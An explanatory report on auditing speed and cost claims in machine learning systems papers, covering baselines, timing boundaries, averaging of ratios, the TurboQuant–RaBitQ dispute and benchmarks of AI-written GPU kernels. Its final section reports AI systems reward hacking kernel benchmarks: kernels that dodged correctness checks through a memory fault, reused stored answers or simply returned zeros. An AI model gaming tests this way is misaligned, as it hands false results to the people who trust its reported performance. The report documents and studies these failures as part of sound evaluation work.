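# Audits of speed, cost and efficiency claims in machine learning systems papers

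## What an efficiency claim compares, and how it can mislead

Machine learning systems research is the branch of computer science that tries to train and run AI models with less time, hardware, energy or money. Its papers usually express their results as ratios between a new method and an older one, such as twice the speed, a tenth of the memory or a third of the cost. The ratio a paper is best known for is its headline claim. Engineers choosing software and analysts forecasting computing needs reuse these claims, often without the measurement conditions. An audit is an independent check of a claim. The auditor may rerun the code, measure the same thing differently, or systematically read many papers to see how researchers made their comparisons.

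The most common ratio is the speedup, which is the baseline's time to reach a target divided by the new method's time. The baseline is the existing method, together with the code, settings and hardware that the testers gave it. A speedup of 2 means the new method takes half as long, and a speedup below 1 means it is slower. The same division works for memory, energy or dollars.

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the room for error is in choosing which quantities to compare. Authors choose the resource to count, which in training may be steps (updates to the model's weights), tokens (the word fragments a model reads), arithmetic operations, seconds or dollars. Measurements in seconds can describe throughput, the work completed per second, or latency, the time one user waits, and a system can improve one by worsening the other. Authors also choose the target, the baseline, the hardware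 and the timing boundary, which determines whether the measured time includes steps such as loading data, compiling the program or training a model.

If the two methods stop at results of different quality, the ratio of their run times compares two different tasks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, therefore ask for the time each method needs to reach a stated quality, which this report calls matched quality. In their field, software that designs mechanical structures, one published speedup fell from 134 to about 3.5 as they corrected choices like this step by step.

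### One pair of programs, three speedups

An invented example shows how much the choices made in a comparison can change the reported number. Two programs search a collection of documents for the best match to each of 1,000 queries. Program A, the baseline, compares every query with every document. Program B, the new one, first builds an index that groups similar documents, then searches only the groups likely to contain the best match.

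| What the tester counts | Program A | Program B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per query | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10x |
| Seconds to answer the 1,000 queries | 30 | 10 | 3x |
| Seconds for the whole job, with loading (3 s each) and B's index (17 s) | 33 | 30 | 1.1x |

B makes a tenth of the comparisons but still takes a third of the time, because it jumps around in memory, while A reads through memory in order, which computers do quickly. All three ratios are correct. Someone who searches the collection once gets a 1.1x speedup. Someone who builds the index once and runs a hundred such batches gets 2.9x (3,003 seconds against 1,020), so the 3x figure is a good summary for that user.

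Now suppose B finds the best match for only 950 of the 1,000 queries, and has to search twice as far to find them all. At matched quality, its search takes 20 seconds, so the speedup falls from 3x to 1.5x, and B is slower on the whole job, at 40 seconds to 33. Hardware prices can also cancel the savings. If B needs a machine that rents for three times as much per hour, a 3x speedup saves no money on the search.

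### Three faults

Most of the problems that auditors find fall under three headings, and the two programs can illustrate each.

Omitted work is computation or expense that the result needs but the reported figure leaves out. For example, a reported 3x search speedup misleads someone who will search only once, because it leaves out the 17 seconds of indexing.

A baseline is unfair if it runs slower than it should. Suppose the test machine has eight processor cores, and B uses all of them while A uses one. If changing a few lines lets A use all eight and finish its search in 5 seconds, A is twice as fast as B. Yang and Wang describe how a learned method can get credit this way for an advantage that comes from its implementation. This can happen without cheating, because authors know their own method well and may spend months tuning it, while the older one runs on its default settings.

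A benchmark quirk is a feature of the test that lets a method score well without being better in use. For example, if all 1,000 queries concern the same few documents, B repeatedly reads the same small part of memory and runs faster than it would on ordinary queries.

The timings in these cases are correct, and B did answer those queries in 10 seconds. The claim goes wrong when it covers more than the measurement did, for instance when "answered these queries three times as fast" becomes "makes search three times cheaper". Rerunning the original script may therefore settle very little, because it will print 3x again. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, point out that a result can be strictly reproducible and still meaningless if the comparison behind it was flawed. Their example is metric learning, the training of models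 to judge how alike two items are. Papers in that field combined their proposed idea with new network layers and new optimizers (the rules that update a model's weights), compared the combination with older baselines that had none of these, and credited the idea with the whole difference.

### A short history

These complaints predate modern AI. In *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses*, Bailey (1991) gave mock advice to colleagues with disappointing results from parallel computers, which split a job among many processors. One tip is to time only a program's inner kernel and report its rate as the whole application's, which is omitted work. Several others make the baseline unfair by leaving the rival Cray supercomputer's code untuned, timing it while the machine is busy, or choosing an obsolete rival to claim "100 times faster than a VAX 11/780". Another compares 32-bit results with other people's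 64-bit results, so quality is not matched. Bailey, who worked at NASA, took the tips from recent papers and talks but named none of them. The article is therefore good evidence that insiders knew of these habits, but it doesn't show how common they were.

By 2010 the argument had moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which programmers had begun to use for general computing. Studies had claimed that GPUs were between 10x and 1,000x faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) compared well-tuned versions of fourteen kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, on an Nvidia GPU and an Intel CPU. The GPU was 2.5x faster on average. It was slower on two kernels and 14.9x faster on one, a collision detection routine. For a fluid simulation where an earlier paper had reported a 114x speedup, they measured 5x. They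 attributed much of the difference to studies that had compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code.

All the authors worked for Intel, which is a reason for caution because Intel sells CPUs. But they left out the time needed to move data to and from the GPU, which favors Nvidia's chip. Nvidia replied within days. TechSpot reported its complaint that Intel had tested a last-generation GPU. According to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, Nvidia also asked whether Intel's CPU tuning resembled anything found in real use. The second objection is harder to dismiss. A scientist with slow CPU code and no time to tune it might well gain far more than 2.5x by moving to a well-made GPU program. That speedup would be real, but it would partly reflect programming effort, so it would be a poor guide to how the chips compare.

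McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, examined systems that spread large computations over many processor cores. Papers on such systems often showed that speed kept rising as cores were added. But a program scales well if it does a lot of wasteful work that divides easily among cores, and removing that work makes the program faster even though it then scales less well. Bailey had already suggested getting "fully linear" speedup by making the one-processor version slow enough. McSherry, Isard and Murray therefore wrote plain single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time on one core, ran them on a laptop, and compared their speed with the systems' published times. Their measure, COST, is the amount of hardware a system needs before it outperforms a competent single-threaded program.

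The single thread took 300 seconds to run twenty rounds of PageRank, which ranks the members of a network by their links, on a Twitter network of about 1.5 billion links. Of four systems running on 128 cores, one was faster, at 249 seconds, and the others took from 419 to 857. To find which parts of the network connect, the best of the large systems took 200 seconds, while a better algorithm on one thread took 15. McSherry and colleagues admit that their comparisons are "neither perfect nor always fair". They did not run the large systems themselves, and those systems may offer things a laptop program lacks, such as surviving the failure of a machine. A user who needs that should not care much that a laptop is faster. The gap still shows that a scaling curve reveals little about speed when the baseline is the system itself.

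### Why fewer operations can take as long

When data reach a processor more slowly than it can use them, cutting the arithmetic saves no time. Lee and colleagues found that two of their fourteen kernels were limited in this way. The GPU ran them 5.3 and 5 times as fast as the CPU, close to the 4.7-fold difference in how quickly the two chips can read memory.

Time can also fall while the operations stay the same. McSherry and colleagues kept their PageRank algorithm and changed only the order in which it visited the links, so that the data it needed next was more often already in the processor's small, fast cache. With the network held in memory, the run time fell from 275 seconds to 110, but reordering the links took 179 seconds. If the timing includes the reordering, a single run takes 289 seconds, slightly longer than before, and the change saves time overall only from the second run on.

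Efficiency claims about AI training often count tokens. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) lists five budgets for judging an optimizer (tokens, gradient evaluations, arithmetic operations, elapsed time and memory) and notes that the best optimizer can differ for each. In one of Xu's examples, a method needs 20% fewer tokens but makes each step 5% slower, so the speedup is 1.25x in tokens and 1.19x in seconds. The difference is small here, but a method with much slower steps could save tokens and still take longer overall. A method that needs as many tokens as the baseline can also finish sooner if it frees enough memory to process more data at once.

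### Averaging the ratios

Papers seldom test on only one task, so a headline speedup is usually an average, and the arithmetic mean of speedup ratios can give contradictory results. If a new program is twice as fast as the old one on one task and half as fast on another, its speedups are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, an apparent gain of 25%. If the new program is the baseline instead, the old program's speedups are 0.5 and 2, which have the same mean, so each program appears to be 25% faster than the other.

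The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the *n* ratios together and takes the *n*th root, so 2 and 0.5 give √(2 × 0.5) = 1, whichever program is the baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast software runs after AI models have repaired it, uses the geometric mean for this reason.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected to the geometric mean because it does not follow the total time for the work, which Smith considered the only measure that ultimately matters. Suppose one computer takes 1 second on a first program and 1,000 on a second, while another takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but the first computer takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. For rates, Smith preferred the harmonic mean (the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals) because it does follow total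 time.

Nematallah (2026) argues in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that the choice of mean should depend on its purpose, which seems right. When the tasks are stages of one job, their times add up, so the correct average is the harmonic mean of the rates, weighted by the work in each stage. The geometric mean is correct when the tasks are separate benchmarks with no natural weights and a 10% gain on one is worth as much as a 10% gain on another. Most speedup tables in AI papers report separate benchmarks of this kind.

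The choice of average can greatly change the reported speedup. The raw measurements of Lee and colleagues give an arithmetic mean of 3.6x, a geometric mean of 2.5x (the figure they published) and a harmonic mean of 1.8x. The harmonic mean is the overall speedup for someone whose CPU had spent equal time on each of the fourteen kernels. The choice can also change which system ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that speed up existing programs, Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, at 2.13x, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the main score. That score ranks the agents in the same order as a harmonic mean that treats failed and slower attempts as no change. Yet Nematallah found that most papers at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not state which average they had used.

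### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Three terms for checking a result are defined here because their meanings have often been swapped. Repeating a result means running the authors' experiment again in their own setup, which is close to the definition in the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*. (Raff and colleagues use the word only when the original authors check their own result.) Reproducing a result means that a separate team gets it elsewhere with the authors' code. Replicating a result means getting it with independently written code. The last two definitions follow *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), in which ACM, the computing society that awards badges to checked papers, swapped its definitions of the two words. A paper that earned a "replicated" badge before the change therefore passed what ACM now calls reproduction.

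Repeating a speed measurement exposes a slip in the reported numbers or a single lucky run. Reproducing it on other hardware exposes a gain specific to one machine. Replicating it can expose a gain that came from skilful coding, which would have helped the baseline just as much. But a team can faithfully replicate an unfair comparison, including its baseline, and get the same unfair result. To find the three faults, an auditor usually has to change the experiment by tuning the baseline, moving the timing boundary or trying different inputs. Lee and colleagues tuned the baseline CPU code. McSherry and colleagues reran none of the systems they criticized, and only needed to add a baseline that the original papers had left out.

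## A disputed case: Google's TurboQuant and the RaBitQ baseline

TurboQuant is a method from a Google-led team for compressing vectors, the lists of numbers that AI models compute with. In 2025, TurboQuant reported preparing data for search more than a million times faster than RaBitQ, an earlier method from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. RaBitQ's creators replied that the tests had run RaBitQ on one processor core and TurboQuant on a GPU. They also complained that TurboQuant gave their work too little credit. The evidence is much clearer for the complaint about speed than for the one about credit.

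### How the two methods compress a vector

A search engine can represent each document as a vector with, say, 1,536 coordinates and look for the documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). A language model also computes inner products. Its KV cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the text it has already read. The inner products of the current word's vector with the stored keys, called attention logits, determine how much weight each earlier word gets. Storing the document vectors or the KV cache takes a lot of memory, which quantization reduces by using fewer bits for each coordinate.

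*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) starts the same way as the RaBitQ paper it compares against, *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space* (Gao, Gou and colleagues). Both methods store each vector's length separately, scale the vector to length 1, and multiply it by a random rotation matrix. Before the rotation, a few coordinates may hold most of the length, and a coarse scale would round the others badly. The rotation spreads the length almost evenly, so each coordinate of a 1,536-dimensional vector falls near zero, with a typical size of 1/√1,536, or about 0.026. Because this pattern is the same for all data, neither method has to be fitted to the data first. Product quantization, an older technique, sorts sample vectors into clusters and builds its code from those clusters, which takes time.

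The last step is to round each coordinate to one of 2^*b* values, where *b* is the number of bits per coordinate. TurboQuant uses a fixed list of values that minimizes the mean squared error. For 2 bits and 1,536 dimensions, the values are about ±0.012 and ±0.039. RaBitQ uses evenly spaced values, but first scales the vector by a factor that keeps the rounded vector close to the original direction.

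Rounding to minimize squared error slightly biases inner product estimates. RaBitQ removes this bias with one correction number per vector. TurboQuant's second variant removes it by rounding each coordinate with one bit fewer and using the spare bit for QJL, a 1-bit code for the remaining error.

### What Google announced

TurboQuant became widely known on March 24, 2026, through *TurboQuant*, a post on Google's research blog (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026). The post reported that the method reduced KV cache memory by at least 6x and increased speed by up to 8x, with "zero accuracy loss". Shares in memory-chip makers fell within days. Both ratios use an uncompressed cache as the baseline, so they don't show how TurboQuant compares with other compression methods.

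The 8x speedup covers only the calculation of attention logits, and compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit keys on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The GPU reads one-eighth as much data with the 4-bit keys, which matches the speedup. But Zandieh and colleagues themselves counted an uncompressed cache as 16 bits per number, and the same reasoning allows a speedup of only about 4x over 16-bit keys.

The paper's results also don't fully support the memory claim. A 6x reduction from 16 bits leaves about 2.7 bits per number. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, Zandieh and colleagues matched the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B model's average score of 50.06 at 3.5 bits, a 4.6x reduction. At 2.5 bits, a 6.4x reduction, the score fell slightly to 49.44.

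### A speedup of 1.7 million

TurboQuant (Zandieh et al.) lists the seconds each method, including RaBitQ, needed to quantize a dataset at 4 bits per coordinate. The ratio in the last row is calculated here from those figures.

| Method | 200 dimensions | 1,536 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quantization | 37.04 | 239.75 | 494.42 |
| RaBitQ | 597.25 | 2,267.59 | 3,957.19 |
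| TurboQuant | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |
| RaBitQ time ÷ TurboQuant time | 850,000 | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |

Zandieh and colleagues wrote that all their experiments used a single Nvidia A100 GPU, but also that RaBitQ could not use a GPU and therefore ran "significantly slower on CPU". Readers could infer that the two methods ran on different hardware, but not that RaBitQ was limited to one CPU core. In the public statement *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, RaBitQ's first author, Gao, quotes a May 2025 email from Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author: "we were using a single-core CPU instance, and multiprocessing was indeed disabled". The test used Daliri's own Python translation of RaBitQ, and Python usually runs far slower than C++. RaBitQ's official C++ code was already public and used many cores by default.

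Testing RaBitQ on a CPU was defensible in April 2025, because Fehér and Long, with colleagues at Nvidia and in the RaBitQ group, did not publish a GPU version until 2026. That version shows that TurboQuant was wrong to call running RaBitQ on a GPU "impossible". The test was unfair because it used one core and a slow translation of RaBitQ's code, and the paper disclosed neither.

### The re-run on equal hardware

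Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) timed both methods again in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*. The team includes RaBitQ's creators, who have a stake in the result, as TurboQuant's creators did in theirs, but they published all the code they used. They quantized 100,000 vectors from each of three datasets at 4 bits. Their timings included the rotation but not copying data to the GPU. With both methods on an A100, RaBitQ was about 1.2 times as fast as TurboQuant at 200 dimensions and 1.8 times as fast at 1,536 and 3,072.

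They also ran a faster version of RaBitQ on a server with 48 CPU cores, and its times were of the same order of magnitude as TurboQuant's on the GPU. This test is less like-for-like because the faster version has a shortcut for the rotation that TurboQuant's released code lacks.

TurboQuant ran up to about a hundred times slower than published when Gao and colleagues tested the released code on the same model of GPU. A rough count of operations suggests that this code cannot run as fast as published. Rotating one vector of 3,072 dimensions with a full matrix takes a multiplication and an addition for each of the matrix's 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so 100,000 vectors need about 1.9 trillion operations. Finishing in the published 0.0021 seconds would require about 900 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion for ordinary 16-bit matrix arithmetic. A faster rotation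 method could explain the published figure, as could a timer that stopped before the GPU finished, which is an easy mistake because a program hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting. Gao and colleagues don't identify the cause.

If TurboQuant's true time at 1,536 dimensions is a hundred times the published one, the ratio falls from 1.7 million to about 17,000, so most of the gap still comes from the RaBitQ measurement. The Python translation, the single core and the GPU's advantage over a CPU have to account for that 17,000, and for the further factor of 1.8 by which RaBitQ is faster on equal hardware.

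The 1.8x figure also calls for caution, because RaBitQ's creators wrote one of the two programs and used the other unchanged, so part of the gap may come from better programming. Ann, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, have a rival method to promote but are not part of the dispute. On a GPU at 4 bits, they measured 0.022 seconds for TurboQuant's basic variant and 0.040 for RaBitQ's. With the variants for inner products, TurboQuant took 0.066 seconds and RaBitQ took 0.039. On this evidence, the two methods are within a factor of two of each other, and which is faster depends on the variant.

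In the first two rows of the table, RaBitQ took nine times as long as product quantization at 1,536 dimensions. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) found the opposite. Product quantization took between 62 and 1,062 times as long as RaBitQ, mainly because it has to learn its code from the data and RaBitQ does not. But at the lowest bit rate, product quantization was 29.5 points more accurate than RaBitQ on vectors of 128 dimensions and 2.3 points less accurate at 1,024.

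### Quality at the same number of bits

Methods compared on speed should also be matched on quality. Zandieh and colleagues reported that TurboQuant found the right search result more often than RaBitQ in every experiment. Gao and colleagues found the reverse on the same three data sources, at both 2 and 4 bits. They repeated each test ten times with new random rotations, and the RaBitQ scores in the TurboQuant paper fell below the normal spread of their own RaBitQ scores. The gap was widest at 2 bits and almost disappeared when the search could return several dozen candidates.

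Ann and colleagues derived the expected errors mathematically and found a more mixed result. For reconstructing a vector at 4 bits, TurboQuant's mean squared error is slightly lower than RaBitQ's (0.0095 versus 0.0115). For inner products, TurboQuant's dedicated variant has about four times RaBitQ's squared error. Ann and colleagues conclude that no existing method is best by every criterion.

To test the KV cache, Gao and colleagues had to repair TurboQuant's code, which would not run as released because it depended on an unpublished GPU package and had several bugs. They put both methods into the same framework, using TurboQuant's basic variant. In one test, they hid a passage in a long text and asked Llama-3.1-8B about it, using 15 text lengths and 10 positions for the passage. The uncompressed model scored 0.987 out of 1.

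| Bits per key coordinate | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| 2.5 | 0.951 | 0.709 |

At 2.5 bits, TurboQuant failed mostly on texts longer than 32,000 tokens. On LongBench, the gap at 2.5 bits was much smaller, with RaBitQ scoring 48.64 and TurboQuant 47.78, and the two were comparable at 3.5 bits.

The two groups calculate the label "2.5 bits" differently. Zandieh and colleagues derive it from 32 coordinates at 3 bits and 96 at 2 bits, but these average 2.25. Gao and colleagues reach 2.5 by also counting two 16-bit scaling numbers for each vector. Their labels cover only the keys, and they stored the values at 2 bits throughout.

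RaBitQ's creators made the repairs, so a remaining bug could in principle explain TurboQuant's poor score at 2.5 bits. Tests by people outside the dispute make that explanation less likely.

### TurboQuant in a working system

*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat, tested the method in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The three have no stake in RaBitQ, which they didn't test. They used four models, from 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and five benchmarks covering long documents, mathematics, science and programming. They compared TurboQuant with the uncompressed 16-bit cache and with FP8, an 8-bit number format that recent GPUs can calculate with directly. Google's headline claims don't include a comparison with FP8.

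| Cache format | Cache capacity | Throughput, Llama-3.3-70B | Long-document score, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, uncompressed | 1x | 100% | 45.8% |
| FP8 | 2x | about 100% | 43.1% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4x | 75% | 43.0% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | up to 3.4x | 75% | 42.3% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | up to 3.7x | 66% | 31.2% |

TurboQuant does save memory, though less than 6x, but every setting lowered throughput, and latency rose by about 10% to 68%. TurboQuant compresses only the storage, so the GPU has to expand the numbers back to 16 bits before using them, and that work grows with the amount of text in the cache. Google's 8x speedup and this slowdown can both be correct, because the speedup is for computing attention logits, which is only part of what a model does. But Zandieh and Mirrokni also wrote that models ran faster overall with TurboQuant, whereas vLLM's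 users should expect a slowdown. The comparison isn't final, since vLLM has its own version of the code and better GPU programs might recover some of the lost speed.

At 4 bits, accuracy fell by between 1 and 4 points on most benchmarks. At 3 bits, the level at which Zandieh and Mirrokni had reported no compromise in accuracy, Qwen3-30B lost about 20 points on hard reasoning tasks. Google's published tests may be accurate for the mostly small models and different tasks they covered, but they were a poor guide to performance on long chains of reasoning, where a model repeatedly uses a compressed record of its own earlier reasoning.

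Kurtić and colleagues found a setting where TurboQuant helps. They sent a burst of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, running on four H100s with little spare memory. The uncompressed cache filled up and later requests had to queue, so the 99th-percentile wait for the first token reached about 17 seconds. With TurboQuant, more requests fitted in memory and the wait stayed under 3.5 seconds. FP8 reduced it further, to about 1.3 seconds, which limits TurboQuant's role to machines where even an FP8 cache doesn't fit.

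### Results in the method's favor

Companies have nevertheless adopted TurboQuant. Qdrant, which makes a database for vector search, compared 4-bit TurboQuant with its existing compression, which takes twice the space. On four datasets, TurboQuant's search accuracy ranged from about 1 point lower to 4.6 points higher. Qdrant has an interest in its new feature, but it also had reason to run the baseline properly, because the baseline was its own product. Elastic, which sells a rival search system, reports that its own method compares vectors 10 to 40 times faster than TurboQuant on an Apple laptop chip, but this figure needs an outside check, as Google's does.

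Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker AMD prepared the method for production in *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*. They dropped QJL, the 1-bit error code that Zandieh and colleagues had added as a second stage for inner products, because it added work without improving accuracy. The tests in *OScaR* (2026), which presents a competing way to compress the KV cache, leave QJL out for a similar reason. Both teams still use the rotation and the rounding.

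Google has also kept building on TurboQuant. *GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes a search library that uses a two-level version of the method. In Google's tests, the library answered on average 1.8 times as many queries per second as the fastest competitor on each dataset. The library has several other improvements, so this figure does not measure the effect of TurboQuant alone.

### The dispute over credit

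Gao's other complaints do not depend on the speed test. One is that Zandieh and colleagues described RaBitQ without mentioning that it also begins with a random rotation. They knew the method in detail, since Daliri had asked RaBitQ's creators for help with the Python translation in January 2025. A reviewer for ICLR, the conference that accepted the TurboQuant paper, also pointed out the similarity and asked for a fuller comparison. According to Gao, Zandieh and colleagues then moved their description of RaBitQ to an appendix.

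The other complaint is that Zandieh and colleagues called RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal, likely due to loose analysis". Gao answers that RaBitQ's creators had already proved that the number of bits it needs to keep large errors rare is within a constant factor of the minimum possible. TurboQuant's proof covers only the average squared error, which is a weaker guarantee against large errors. Each extra bit per coordinate divides that average by four, so on this proof alone, making large errors a hundred times rarer takes about 3.3 more bits. RaBitQ's requirement grows far more slowly. Zandieh and colleagues therefore had no good reason to call RaBitQ's stronger guarantee suboptimal, though TurboQuant may do much better in practice than they have proved.

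In April 2026, Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues complicated the question of who came first. Their paper, *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, pointed to methods they had published in 2021 and 2022 for compressing messages between computers that train a model together. Their EDEN method rotates a vector at random, rounds each coordinate to the same values as TurboQuant, and multiplies the result by a scaling factor. TurboQuant's basic variant is EDEN with that factor fixed at 1. Choosing the factor well reduces the basic variant's error by only 0.13% to 2.25% at 128 dimensions. The difference is large for inner products, where EDEN with 2 bits was more accurate than TurboQuant with 3. Ben-Basat and colleagues didn't compare run times, but they expect them to be very similar.

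EDEN also predates RaBitQ. This weakens Gao's claim that RaBitQ was the first to combine random rotation with vector quantization, but not the claim about optimal guarantees. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their re-run that they had only recently learned of the earlier work.

### Replies and corrections

Daliri replied to RaBitQ's creators on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews. Machine Heart's news report *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct* summarizes the reply in four points. On credit, Daliri argued that random rotation was standard before RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's novelty lies in deriving the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and rounding them optimally. This is a fair answer to Gao, since RaBitQ rounds differently, but a poor one to Ben-Basat and colleagues, who had derived the same distribution in 2021. Daliri also accepted that a closer reading of RaBitQ's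 appendix shows a strict error bound, and promised to correct the TurboQuant paper.

Daliri replied that run times were not central and that the paper would still be valuable without them. This is partly right, since neither the method's accuracy nor Google's 6x and 8x figures depend on those timings. But Zandieh and colleagues claimed in their abstract that TurboQuant reduces indexing time "to virtually zero", and Google promised "near-zero preprocessing time" in its announcement. In Machine Heart's summary, Daliri does not dispute that RaBitQ was timed on a single core using a Python translation.

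The remaining point was that the critics had objected only after TurboQuant became famous. Daliri's own email about the single core dates from May 2025, ten months before Google's announcement. Gao also reports writing to ICLR's program chairs in November 2025, getting no response, and filing a formal complaint in March 2026. Gao says that Amir Zandieh, the paper's first author, promised that month to address the theory and the experiments, but only after the conference, and refused to discuss the similarity of the methods. ICLR's web page for the paper has the "virtually zero" abstract and shows no correction.

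## Retested benchmarks: GPU code written by AI models

Some speed claims come from benchmarks in which an AI model writes a new program and software automatically checks and times it. A flaw in that software can produce many false speedups before anyone reads the code. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for GPU kernels. In July 2026, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, a slowdown, under a stricter test. The stricter tests also confirmed that some AI-written kernels are much faster than the code they replace.

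### How a kernel benchmark works

Each task starts with a reference program, usually written in PyTorch, a library for building AI models. PyTorch normally runs a program one operation at a time and calls a ready-made kernel for each. The AI model reads the reference program and writes a replacement, often in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. The benchmark runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. If the outputs agree, it times both and reports the replacement's speedup over the reference program.

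Kernels that are legitimately faster than PyTorch usually gain their speed through fusion. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a number to each entry and then sets the negative entries to zero. PyTorch writes the result of each step to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for the next. A fused kernel does several steps in one pass, which avoids most of those reads and writes.

All three faults from the first section can occur here. The reference program may run slower than it should, the random inputs may be too alike to expose a wrong kernel, and the timer may miss some of the work. Automation makes these faults more damaging, because a system that generates many kernels and keeps the fastest will also keep any kernel that scores well only because of them. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving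 Code Agents*, a study covering thousands of runs, calls it a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score.

Most of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford University. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

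In February 2025, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translates PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and improves them over many rounds. The company said the kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported a much more modest overall result, a median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench tasks. Its abstract gave 1.52x, the median for the 186 tasks on which the new kernel at least matched PyTorch. Speedups of 50x or more came from particular operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where the company reported 57x. A ratio that large can be real, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row of the other matrix.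 A kernel that does just that will easily beat a general routine that also multiplies all the zeros.

Other large speedup ratios were false. Users of the social network X reran the released kernels and found that one listed as 150x faster than PyTorch was three times slower, so the published ratio was wrong by a factor of about 450. In a statement issued by February 24 and quoted by Halfacree, Sakana said the system had found a memory fault in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and had exploited other flaws in the tasks. The company apologized and promised to revise the paper.

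Sakana had some warning, because according to Halfacree it had already discarded some early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the lab behind the benchmark, lists a closely related fault. The test reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer, so a kernel that computes nothing passes.

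Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later gave a much lower estimate. He expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1x to 2x, according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The paper's median of 1.34x falls within that range. A few absurd ratios barely change a median, so the original paper may have been roughly right about the typical kernel even though the announcement was badly wrong about the best ones.

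*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presents the same team's revised benchmark. A newer version of the team's system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2. After the team removed every task with a flaw that a kernel could exploit, the average was 1.49x. Some kernels in the flawed tasks had shown false speedups of 50x to 120x.

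Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. On its twelve tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when computing a network's output, with smaller gains for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights during training. Each kernel cost about $5 in AI model fees. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on input sizes that the system had not optimized for, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. Sakana designed both the benchmark and the system that wrote the kernels, but it published the code and kernels so that others could check them.

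Later researchers have had to clean Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer agents with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, it takes the fastest kernel marked correct and reviews it. If the kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch, the paper rejects it and reviews the next fastest.

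### Repairs to KernelBench

Stanford's update also fixed faults unrelated to cheating. Dozens of tasks had finished within microseconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so the fixed delay of starting a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The lab enlarged these tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds each. For example, the task for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

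METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had dropped 43 tasks from its own study of KernelBench. In some of them, the answer didn't depend on the input, such as the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. The mean is the same for any data, so a kernel can return it without computing anything and still be correct. Stanford repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced those it couldn't repair. It still recommends reading the code of any kernel with a very high score, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones.

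### KernelBench-Verified

In *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford tested seven AI models on all 250 tasks, using Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each model had five independent attempts at each task and could not see errors and revise its code. A model's score is the geometric mean speedup of its fastest correct attempts, over the tasks it solved. They left three Level 2 tasks out of the averages because the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5's code for these tasks simply returned zeros, which produced apparent speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

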